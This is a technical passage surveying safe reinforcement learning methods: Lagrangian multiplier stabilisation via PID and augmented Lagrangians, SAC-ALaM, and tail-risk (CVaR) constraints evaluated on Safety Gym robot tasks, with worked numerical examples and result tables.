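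In the two-step problem with a budget of 1.95, the first move leaves 0.95 and a second would cost 1, so an agent that must keep every episode within budget moves exactly once, for a return of 1. This is 9 percent less than the best return under the tail constraint at α = 0.1, and 49 percent less than the best return under the average constraint.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* applies a similar idea to SAC. Its algorithm, Safe SAC, adds the accumulated cost to the state and subtracts penalties from the reward, so it needs no separate prediction of future cost. There is no penalty while the total cost is within the budget, but if the total ends up over budget, the agent loses w times the whole total, where w is the penalty weight. With w = 0.5 and a budget of 25, an episode with 25 unsafe steps has no penalty and one with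 26 has a penalty of 13. Each further unsafe step adds only 0.5, so the agent has a strong reason not to cross the limit but much less reason to be careful afterwards.

The weight w determines which constraint the policy meets. With w = 0 there is no constraint, and as w goes to infinity, no episode may exceed the budget. The paper also derives a weight that keeps the probability of exceeding the budget below a chosen level. Suppose the best return is 20 without a constraint and 10 if every episode must stay within budget. Exceeding the budget can then raise the agent's return by at most 10. At w = 4, each violation carries a penalty of at least 4 × 25 = 100, so the best policy exceeds the budget in at most 10 percent of episodes.

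A similar bound for the average constraint is less useful because it divides by the gap between the budget and the highest average cost any policy can incur from episodes that stay within the budget. If some policy can use up the budget exactly in every episode, the gap is zero and no finite weight satisfies the bound.

For tail risk, the paper changes the penalty to w times the amount over the budget d. The resulting policy limits the average excess, counting episodes within budget as zero. The paper calls this a CVaR constraint, but it differs from the one WCSAC uses. By the minimisation formula for CVaR, if the average excess is at most b, the CVaR is at most d + b/α. With a budget of 25, an average excess of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes could still average 30. The user sets w, not b, so the actual limit is known only after training.

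The discount factor causes another difficulty, because the formula divides each penalty by γ^t to give early and late violations the same total penalty. At γ = 0.99, this division multiplies a penalty by 152 at step 500 and by about 23,000 at the end of a 1,000-step episode. The critic has to predict these values without seeing the time step, since the paper adds only the accumulated cost to the state. The problem largely disappears with shorter episodes.

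The paper reports better returns, better constraint satisfaction or both compared with leading methods. But its comparison with WCSAC uses α = 0.9, which mainly tests control of the average. It does not show whether tracking the remaining budget would control the worst tenth of episodes better than WCSAC does at α = 0.1.

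## Keeping the penalty weights stable

Most of the methods described so far rely on a penalty weight that changes during training. This weight is either a single multiplier κ or a value λ(s) that a network outputs for each state. These weights often oscillate, and the agent alternates between breaking the limit and being needlessly cautious.

### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier rises while the cost is over budget, so it peaks when the cost returns to the budget. By then the penalty is too large, so the cost keeps falling, and the multiplier comes down only after the cost has been under budget for some time.

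Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost changes by 10 × (1 − κ) per round of training, so it stays constant at the right multiplier, κ = 1. Before each change in cost, κ changes by 0.02 times the excess cost. The middle column below follows this rule from a cost of 35. In the last column, κ also changes by 0.05 times the latest change in cost.

| Round | Plain update: κ / cost | With the added term: κ / cost |
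|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 35.0 | 1.00 / 35.0 |
| 3 | 1.45 / 24.9 | 1.24 / 28.0 |
| 6 | 1.19 / 15.0 | 1.06 / 24.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 / 25.2 | 0.98 / 24.7 |
| 13 | 0.81 / 35.1 | 0.99 / 25.0 |

The plain update cycles even though it starts at exactly the right multiplier, and the cost returns to 35 after 13 rounds. The added term lowers κ while the cost is still over budget but already falling, which removes most of the overshoot.

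Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control theory. The plain update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a quarter-cycle lag between error and response is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. If C is the cost, b is how strongly it responds to κ, and K_I and K_P are the two step sizes (0.02 and 0.05 above), the example in continuous time is

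C″ + bK_P C′ + bK_I(C − d) = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, and K_P supplies the friction. Without friction, the oscillation never dies out. In real problems, the curvature of the reward and cost usually provides some friction, but it may be too little. SAC probably adds further delay, because its safety critic needs time to learn the costs of a changed policy.

### PID control

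Stooke and colleagues replace the plain update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

κ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

Δ is the current cost minus the budget. The integral I is the running sum of Δ, which cannot fall below zero, and the derivative D is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The integral term is necessary because the terms in Δ and D vanish once the cost is steady at the budget, where the agent usually still needs a penalty. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget.

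Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO on Safety Gym, using the undiscounted cost of whole episodes. On DoggoGoal2, with a budget of 50, raising K_I alone shrank the oscillations, but the return fell because the penalty jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 or 1 damped the oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I. On all four tasks in this comparison, the proportional term reduced total violations during training for K_I below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1, though they warn that it can be unstable.

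The controller's settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the right multiplier and the right values of K_P, K_I and K_D are also ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, this made the learning curves nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

### What the 2025 study found

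In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) asked how much the multiplier matters and whether PID control helps. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers on each of four navigation tasks, using 10 million steps and ten seeds per setting. The best multiplier varied between tasks, and returns dropped quickly at higher values. The plain automatic update matched the best fixed value on Circle1 and Goal1 and beat it on Button1 and Push1.

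The automatic update's advantage seems to come from low early penalties. The agent first learns to earn reward and only later reduces its cost, whereas a fixed multiplier makes it cautious from the start. This order suits training in a simulator, but on a physical robot the early violations would happen in the real world. The OQ-SAC algorithm in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* uses a fixed multiplier for each task.

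Spoor and colleagues then compared the plain update with proportional-integral (PI) control, which omits the derivative term, over six seeds. The violation columns give the share of time steps with a cost above 25, counted from when training first reached that limit.

| Task | Violations, plain | Violations, PI | Best return, plain | Best return, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 47.0 | 47.8 |
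| Goal1 | 47.3% | never reached the limit | 18.8 | – |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.0 | 3.6 |

PI control made the multiplier steadier on all four tasks but reduced violations on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PI control needs tuning.

However, their settings make this a weak test of the proportional term. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues mostly used a K_P of 0.25 or 1. With these settings, a cost 25 over the limit adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier through the proportional term, and the integral term grows by the same amount per update. If the multiplier is updated once per 20,000 steps, it needs 8 million steps to reach 1, which may be why PI control never reached the limit on Goal1.

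All of this concerns PPO. In a preliminary test of SAC-Lagrangian with fixed multipliers on Circle1, Spoor and colleagues found a worse trade-off between return and cost than with PPO. The test used only five seeds, and its entropy temperature of 0.00001 left almost no entropy bonus.

A steadier multiplier also does not necessarily reduce the highest costs. *Saute RL* (2022) compared PID control with an ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian on a Car Goal task, using costs recorded during training. PID control had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). Even after much tuning, the two methods did not differ significantly overall.

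Later work has tried other controllers. *LOCU* (2026) found that PID control was stable only in a narrow range of settings when there were several constraints at once. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining oscillation to sensitive settings and the lag of PID control. It uses a controller designed to reject disturbances, and reports up to 74 percent fewer violations and up to 67 percent lower average costs.

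Jumping straight to the best multiplier κ for the current policy, to remove the lag, would make κ switch between two extremes. Because the ordinary Lagrangian is linear in κ, the best value is the maximum allowed when the cost is over budget and zero when it is under. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this switching by changing the objective and finding the multiplier with a short numerical search. The method met the mean-cost budget in all six settings tested.

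### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian, a technique from the 1960s, changes the policy's objective as well as its multiplier. For a constraint g ≤ 0, where g is the cost minus the budget, it replaces the usual penalty κg with

[max(0, κ + ρg)² − κ²] / (2ρ).

The slope of this expression with respect to g is max(0, κ + ρg), which is the effective penalty weight on cost. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, a cost 10 over budget immediately raises this weight to 1.5, before κ changes. The weight falls again as soon as the cost does.

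This resembles PI control, and *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves the connection. The multiplier κ is a running sum of past violations, and ρg is proportional to the current one, so their sum is a PI controller with K_P equal to ρ. PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method produce the same sequence of solutions for equality constraints, and can converge to the same set of solutions for inequality constraints such as a cost budget. *SPPID* (2026) extends the connection to controllers with a derivative term.

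The equivalence explains why a larger K_P damps oscillations, and also why K_P can't be raised indefinitely, because a very steep penalty makes the objective hard to optimise. The equivalence holds only when each multiplier update is paired with a single gradient step on the policy. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when there are several policy steps per multiplier update.

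The quadratic term also helps hold the cost at the budget of 25. In the spring example, when κ = 1, the reward gained from each unit of cost exactly equals the penalty, so the ordinary Lagrangian gives every cost level the same value. The augmented version penalises a cost of 26 more steeply than it rewards one of 24, which makes the budget a stable equilibrium. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses the same term to stabilise diffusion policies and reports that they met the safety limit on every task tested.

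### Why a multiplier network is harder to stabilise

FAC's multiplier network inherits the lag of a single multiplier and adds problems of its own. Because all states share the network's weights, a gradient step of size η at state s changes the multiplier at another state u by approximately

η(F(s) − d) ∇λ(s)·∇λ(u),

where F(s) is the predicted cost from s and ∇λ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose η is 0.1, the cost at a dangerous state is 1 over the limit, and the product of gradients is 4 for that state with itself and 3 with a safe neighbour. The multiplier then rises by 0.4 at the dangerous state, four times the intended 0.1, and by 0.3 at the neighbour, where it should not rise at all. The policy becomes too cautious around the hazard, and the later correction can spill back in the same way.

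The network can also lose penalties that are still needed. Once the policy avoids a hazard, new data rarely include it, and old data eventually drop out of the replay buffer. Updates at other states may then lower the multiplier at the hazard, so the policy can drift back into it.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2026) addresses these problems with SAC-ALaM, an algorithm that combines SAC with a quadratic penalty and a different way of training the network.

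### Deriving SAC-ALaM

The constraint is F(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state, where F is a feasibility function of the current policy. Zhang and colleagues turn it into an equation by adding a slack p(s) ≥ 0, which measures the room to spare, and requiring F(s) + p(s) = 0. The penalty at each state is

λ(F + p) + (ρ/2)(F + p)².

For a given F, the slack that minimises this is p = max(−λ/ρ − F, 0). Substituting it replaces F + p with m = max(F, −λ/ρ), and the actor's loss becomes

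J(π) = E[β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λ(s)m(s) + (ρ/2)m(s)²].

The slope of the penalty with respect to F is max(λ + ρF, 0). At the solution of an ordinary Lagrangian, the corresponding slope is λ itself. The new multiplier should therefore equal the price that the policy has just faced:

λ_target(s) = max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0).

When λ = 0.5 and ρ = 2, a state with F = 0.3 violates the constraint, and its target is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If F = −0.4, the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the target is 0. The penalty is flat when F is below −λ/ρ = −0.25, so it no longer affects the policy in this second case.

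The network learns these targets by regression, minimising

J(λ) = E[(λ(s) − λ_target(s))²],

with the targets treated as constants. A state exactly on its limit has its current multiplier as its target, so the loss counteracts any spill-over from neighbouring states. Gradient ascent gives such a state no weight at all.

This difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. At the first regression step, the gradient of the loss is −2ρF∇λ wherever the target is above zero, so a descent step moves in the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent. Regression can differ only where the target is cut off at zero, or in later steps if the targets stay fixed. SAC-ALaM updates the multiplier once every 200 policy steps and takes five small regression steps per update, so it may get only part of the way to the target.

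The penalty factor ρ grows during training and never decreases. While a constraint is active, the target formula gives F = (λ_target − λ)/ρ, so a larger ρ means a smaller violation for the same change in the multiplier. After each multiplier update, the algorithm computes the root mean square of m over the batch. If this exceeds 1/ρ, the algorithm multiplies ρ by 1.01, so doubling ρ takes 70 increases. A cap of 5 on ρ prevents exploding gradients.

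### A target that cannot fall

In SAC-ALaM, F is the cost value function, the discounted number of future violations, so it is never negative. Without a tolerance, the target λ + ρF is therefore never below the current multiplier λ, and the example with F = −0.4 could not occur. One violation early in training would raise the penalty at that state, and no later safe behaviour there would produce a lower target. SAC's random actions worsen this because they make F slightly positive wherever an accident is possible.

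In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the constraint to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to keep the policy from becoming too conservative. The target becomes max(λ + ρ(F − 0.1), 0), so a multiplier can fall where F is below 0.1. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 2, a state with F = 0.3 has a target of 0.9, and one with F = 0 has a target of 0.3.

Penalty weights still fall slowly after an increase. At ρ = 2, a state with F = 2 raises its target by 3.8 in one round, while a perfectly safe state lowers it by at most 0.2, so undoing that one increase would take at least 19 rounds. To guard against underestimating risk, the algorithm also uses the larger prediction of two cost critics, averaged over five sampled actions, but any overestimate above 0.1 in a safe state raises the penalty there.

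If cost accrues at a steady rate, a discounted limit of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 allows one unsafe step in 1,000, while the usual budget of 25 allows 25 times as many.

### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal multiplier function, and that any limit point of the policies is globally optimal for the constrained problem. The multipliers converge weakly, meaning that averages of λ over regions of states converge, but its value at a single state may not.

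The proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy and that F is convex in the policy at every state. Convexity fails in navigation, as with FAC's theorem about returns, because averaging a left turn and a right turn around a hazard gives a path straight into the hazard. Researchers often restore convexity by describing a policy through how often it visits each state and action, because expected cost is linear in those frequencies. Zhang and colleagues say this is difficult with a separate constraint for every state, and they keep convexity as an assumption.

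The theorem also requires the multiplier network to fit every target exactly and the policy to be fully optimised in every round. Five small regression steps and 200 policy steps only approximate this. The theorem covers deterministic policies, but SAC uses stochastic ones.

The proof also implicitly assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, because it measures each multiplier's distance from one. Suppose there is a single state, the action x lies between −1 and 1, the reward is x, and F = x². This meets the convexity, boundedness and continuity assumptions, and only x = 0 is safe. But for any finite λ of at least 0.5, the best action under the penalty is 1/(2λ), which is unsafe, so the multiplier grows without limit as the action approaches zero. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best safe action is 0.32 and the multiplier settles at 1.58. The tolerance is therefore necessary in this example,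 as well as convenient in practice, but it doesn't help when a starting state is infeasible, because λ grows without limit there too.

### Eight tasks on the same SAC base

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps per run. The tasks included velocity limits for simulated walking and swimming robots, as well as Goal, Circle and Button navigation. All the Lagrangian baselines used SAC:

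- SAC-Lagrangian, with a single multiplier
- SAC-LagNet, which is FAC under another name
- SAC-PID, with the controller of Stooke and colleagues
- ASAC, an augmented Lagrangian method adapted from an on-policy algorithm

The other baselines were a SAC version of feasible policy iteration and two on-policy algorithms, P3O and CRPO.

SAC-Lagrangian and FAC, both built on SAC, oscillated strongly. On the harder tasks, such as Button, SAC-Lagrangian tended to break the constraint severely. FAC's multiplier network made the agent safer on these tasks, but too cautious to earn much reward. ASAC and SAC-PID oscillated less than either, but often had lower returns.

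SAC-ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost, and both were visibly steadier than FAC's on PointCircle2 and the Swimmer velocity task. The overall scores average the last tenth of training and rescale each task's results so that the best and worst become the ends of the scale. These scores rank the algorithms but don't show how far apart they are or whether the best one is safe.

The learning curves show mean episode cost, which is not enough to determine whether the policies are tail-safe. If F stayed at or below 0.1 in every state, a 1,000-step episode would average at most about 1.1 unsafe steps. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes could then average at most 11, which is within a budget of 25. But this argument only works for a policy whose mean cost is at most 2.5, and an average over five seeds can be below that even if one policy's mean is above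 it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the regression step by replacing it with gradient ascent while keeping the quadratic penalty. Training oscillated more, and both return and safety got worse. This supports the regression update as a whole, but fitting the target may not be the reason it helps, since the two updates start in the same direction and may differ in their effective step size.

They also mapped the learned multipliers. On the Goal task, SAC-ALaM's multipliers were high inside obstacles and low in open space. At higher speeds, the multipliers decreased inside the obstacles, which the robot would leave sooner, and increased around them, where it would need more room to brake. FAC's map did not clearly separate the two areas and showed high risk almost everywhere at high speed. On the Circle task, SAC-ALaM's multipliers were symmetrical when the robot was stationary and shifted towards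 the boundary it was heading for when it moved. FAC's multipliers did not reflect this effect of speed.

The patterns make physical sense, even at speeds that were rare in training, but the maps don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' description of the multipliers as "well-calibrated". A robot inside an obstacle already has a cost of 1, so F exceeds 0.1 there under every policy and the target keeps rising. The multiplier values there therefore reflect how much violation the network has accumulated so far, and a threshold that separates safe from unsafe states at one point in training may not do so later.

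## What tighter safety costs in task performance

A steady penalty weight helps an algorithm stay within a strict safety limit, but doing so may greatly reduce the agent's reward. Some of that loss is unavoidable, and some occurs because the algorithm is more cautious than the limit requires.

### Measuring conservatism

A policy is conservative if it gives up more reward than its safety limit requires. One sign is unused budget, the share of the allowed cost that the policy does not incur. If the limit applies to the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (the tail cost), a policy with a tail cost of 10 and a budget of 25 leaves 60 percent unused. A more direct measure is the return lost at equal tail cost, which is the gap between the policy's return and the best return of any known policy with the same or a lower tail cost.

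Unused budget is easy to compute but doesn't always mean lost reward. In *CRAX*, SAC-Lagrangian finished with mean costs of 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on Ant Velocity, against a budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian used most of its budget and earned more reward on both tasks, so staying far below the budget probably reduced SAC-Lagrangian's reward. But a running robot with a speed limit can gain little by using its budget. If it runs just below the limit for 1,000 steps, doubling its speed during the 25 steps that the budget allows would take it only 2.5 percent further.

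In the CityLearn test of ORAC, WCSAC had nearly the same tail cost as ORAC, but its return was about 119 points lower. The gap between WCSAC's return and the best possible return at that tail cost could be larger, because there may be a better policy than ORAC's that nobody has found.

Return and mean cost are not enough to judge whether a policy is needlessly conservative. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 10 in every episode, while another incurs 100 in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 10. If the first policy has the lower return, it looks needlessly conservative, even though its cost in the worst tenth of episodes is 10, compared with 100 for the second.

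*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of episodes that stay within the budget and the average return of those episodes. On PointGoal1, its algorithm, also called SteinGate, and EVO, a competing algorithm that models extreme costs statistically, both kept about 99 percent of episodes within a budget of 25. The average return in those episodes was 9.8 for SteinGate and 3.7 for EVO, so EVO lost at least 62 percent of the achievable return at the same share of safe episodes. These measures don't reflect how far the remaining episodes exceed the budget.

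### The tails of five standard algorithms

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, using its mean action and a new layout each time, and averaged the ten highest episode costs. They call a policy tail-safe if this average, the CVaR at α = 0.1, is at most 25. All costs below are undiscounted. FOCOPS is an on-policy method that limits the size of each policy change.

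| Task | Algorithm | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of the budget | Mean cost | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
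| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

None of these policies was tail-safe, and only CPO on PointGoal1 was safe on average. In the other eight rows, mean costs were 1.9 to 3.5 times the budget, so those algorithms failed to meet even the average constraint they were designed for. Short training may be part of the reason, since these runs lasted one million steps, while Spoor and colleagues used ten million for similar tasks.

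Low return did not mean a policy was safe either. SAC-Lagrangian had no return on PointGoal2, yet the worst tenth of its episodes accounted for almost 90 percent of its total cost. A robot that enters a hazard and stays there would produce this pattern.

### Four stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint, in 38 training runs with one seed each:

- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs) trains a critic to predict future violations. In some runs the agent maximises return where the critic predicts safety and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere, much as in RESPO. Other runs use the critic with a multiplier.
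- **Budget as state** (4 runs) follows Sauté RL. The agent observes how much of its budget remains, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget is overspent.
- **A tail-driven multiplier** (12 runs) keeps SAC-Lagrangian's critic for the average cost but adjusts the multiplier according to the tail of recent episode costs.
- **A quantile-CVaR critic** (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of the cost return for each state and action, and the actor's penalty is the average of the highest ones.

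In all four, return fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, but the worst-tenth cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where Tetteh and Fleming tried only the tail-driven multiplier and the quantile critic, the worst-tenth cost stayed between 200 and 420 with almost no return. These agents lost reward without gaining tail safety, which is worse than being conservative.

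Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie in places the robot has to pass through, so a penalty that discourages danger also discourages the task. They did not test this explanation, and some details of their methods may also have contributed. The tail-driven multiplier used the ten most recent episodes, so its "worst tenth" was a single episode, which is a very noisy signal. The feasibility critic learned from a violation signal of 0 or 1, without the distance to the limit that helped the reachability method on the quadrotor.

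### OQ-SAC

Tetteh and Fleming next adapted ORAC into an algorithm they call optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC (OQ-SAC). It trains three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles. The actor's loss is the same as WCSAC's, with the predictions averaged over the critics. The tail cost Γ is the average of the four highest quantiles, which corresponds to α = 0.25. To collect data, the algorithm samples an action a from the policy and shifts it slightly:

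a_E = a + 0.03 × a_max × g/‖g‖.

Here a_max is the largest allowed action, and g is the gradient of an optimistic reward estimate minus κ times an optimistic cost estimate. For an action that ranges from −1 to 1, the shift is at most 0.03. ORAC's first shifts can be more than ten times as large, so OQ-SAC explores much less aggressively.

The penalty weight κ is fixed for each task, at 20 to 30 for locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where rewards are much smaller. Training therefore doesn't use the budget, and the user has to find a κ that produces an acceptable tail cost.

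The main experiment covered four locomotion tasks with a speed limit and four navigation tasks. Each cell gives the return, the mean cost and the worst-tenth cost, averaged over three seeds (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 | 3,146 / 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 | 517 / 7.5 / 18 |
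| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 171 / 4.1 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 | 551 / 52 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 | 5.5 / 90 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 | 7.0 / 71 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 | 4.0 / 143 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 | 0.6 / 49 / 396 |

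OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d, one of its five seeds narrowly missed, with a worst-tenth cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on every seed on Ant and Walker2d. On Ant, OQ-SAC's return was 9 percent lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, although the simpler algorithm was already safe enough. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe seed on every locomotion task, and no algorithm was tail-safe on any navigation task.

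OQ-SAC's success on locomotion does not seem to depend on either its tail penalty or its exploratory shift. Tetteh and Fleming replaced the penalty with the average of all 16 quantiles in one variant and removed the shift in another. Both variants remained tail-safe on every seed on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper they also had higher returns (1,246 and 1,162, against 877 for OQ-SAC), though returns varied by 400 to 560 between seeds. *CRAX* shows how imprecise three-seed results can be. On its tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 40 percent either side of the mean with three seeds and 22 percent with five.

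Tetteh and Fleming did not remove both features at once. Every variant also kept the fixed κ, so a large enough fixed penalty may be all these tasks require. In a single run on Ant, training with an adaptive multiplier ended with a return of −628.

They also compared OQ-SAC with a Gaussian WCSAC at α = 0.1:

| Task | WCSAC return | WCSAC worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 |
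| Ant | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 180 |

WCSAC was tail-safe on every seed on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it had not learned the task on Ant. This is weak evidence against the Gaussian critic because Tetteh and Fleming fixed WCSAC's multiplier at 5 for all four tasks, whereas the original WCSAC learns it. They chose OQ-SAC's weight separately for each task, and it was four to six times as large.

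### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that an algorithm can control the tail when safe episodes are both frequent and rewarding. They ran selected OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. All HalfCheetah episodes stayed within the budget, with a median return of 2,931, as did 99.5 percent of Walker2d episodes, with a median return of 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no reward, and on PointButton1, only 7 percent of episodes were both safe and rewarding.

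Part of the association between frequent safe episodes and tail safety holds by definition, because a tail-safe policy must keep at least 90 percent of its episodes within the budget. Predicting whether a tail can be controlled would require knowing which safe episodes are possible before training a policy to produce them.

The type of task is also confounded with the structure of its costs. All the successes came from locomotion, where the cost depends on the robot's own speed, and all the failures came from navigation, where it also depends on the layout. To separate the two, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed and κ = 0.06 throughout:

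| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail cost rises with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards, which failed to learn the task. Even with one hazard, the policy was not tail-safe, although 90 percent of its episodes were safe and those episodes had an average return of 28.0. The small penalty may explain this. At κ = 0.06, 25 unsafe steps reduced the agent's reward by about 1.5 units in an episode with a return of 28, so it had little incentive to avoid them. A test with a larger κ would show whether the one-hazard tail can be controlled.

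### Why results on PointGoal1 disagree

Other studies report much better tails on PointGoal1. McCarthy and colleagues measured the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes, not the worst tenth. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth can average at most 2.5 times as much as the worst quarter, which gives a range for comparison:

| Algorithm and study | Training steps | Worst-tenth cost, as a multiple of the budget |
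|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, Tetteh and Fleming | 1 million | 4.6 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, McCarthy and colleagues | 5 million | 3.1 to 7.8 |
| WCSAC at α = 0.25, McCarthy and colleagues | 5 million | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| ORAC at α = 0.25, McCarthy and colleagues | 5 million | 1.0 to 2.5 |

The two studies' results are consistent for SAC-Lagrangian but conflict for tail constraints, where the stricter methods that Tetteh and Fleming tried stayed above about five times the budget. The choice of risk level cannot explain this gap. Longer training may explain it, as may the shorter episodes and longer simulator time step that McCarthy and colleagues used to speed up learning. Their budget is smaller, but because their episodes are shorter, it allows the same share of unsafe steps.

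The SteinGate result also suggests that the high-cost tail on PointGoal1 can be controlled with enough training, though with a large loss of return. SteinGate is an on-policy method that pursues reward while recent episode costs resemble a safe reference distribution and otherwise only reduces cost. Chemingui and colleagues trained it for ten million steps with six seeds, and 98.7 percent of episodes in the last fifth of training were within the budget. For the worst tenth of episodes to average a cost of 130, the 1.3 percent that exceeded the budget would have to average more than 830, which is unlikely. SteinGate's return of 9.8 was about half of what CPO earned in its safe episodes, but only a quarter of CPO's episodes were safe.

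Keswani and colleagues report a mean cost of 16.9 for Safe Langevin SAC on the same task, but that mean is compatible with a worst-tenth cost as high as 169.

### A tail constraint or a lower average budget

Lowering the budget on average cost also limits the tail cost, and it is simpler than adding a tail constraint. If the mean cost is at most 2.5, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most 25. A tail constraint is worth the extra complexity only if it allows a higher return at the same tail cost.

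Suppose a robot can reach its target by three routes:

- A detour has no cost and a reward of 5.
- A slow crossing always costs 20 and has a reward of 10.
- A short cut has a reward of 12 and costs nothing nine times out of ten, but 100 the tenth time.

With a tail budget of 25 at α = 0.1, the best policy takes the slow crossing in about 94 percent of episodes and the short cut in the rest, for an average return of 10.1. An agent with a budget on average cost chooses the short cut, because its average cost is only 10. To keep the worst tenth of episodes within 25 on average, that budget must be cut to 2.5. The agent then takes the short cut in a quarter of episodes and the detour in the rest, for an average return of 6.75. The return is 50 percent higher under the tail constraint, which allows frequent small costs while limiting rare large ones.

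Without the slow crossing, both constraints would lead to the same policy. The lower average budget would then be the better choice, because a mean is easier to estimate than a tail.

Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on two locomotion tasks, using one seed and average-cost budgets of 25, 10 and 5. They then checked whether the tail cost stayed within 25. On Hopper, a budget of 5 made both algorithms tail-safe, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319, compared with 877 for OQ-SAC. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe with a budget of 10, but its return of 1,693 was 41 percent below OQ-SAC's. None of the three budgets made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah.

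The OQ-SAC variant that penalised only the mean cost scored 2,948 on HalfCheetah and was also tail-safe, so the HalfCheetah gap is not evidence for the tail constraint. No published test has compared the two approaches on a navigation task where a lower average budget achieves tail safety, although the choice between small and large risks should matter most there.

Lowering a safety budget loses more reward as the budget gets stricter. *CRAX* trained PPO-Lagrangian with average budgets of 15, 25 and 35 on its tasks. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained.

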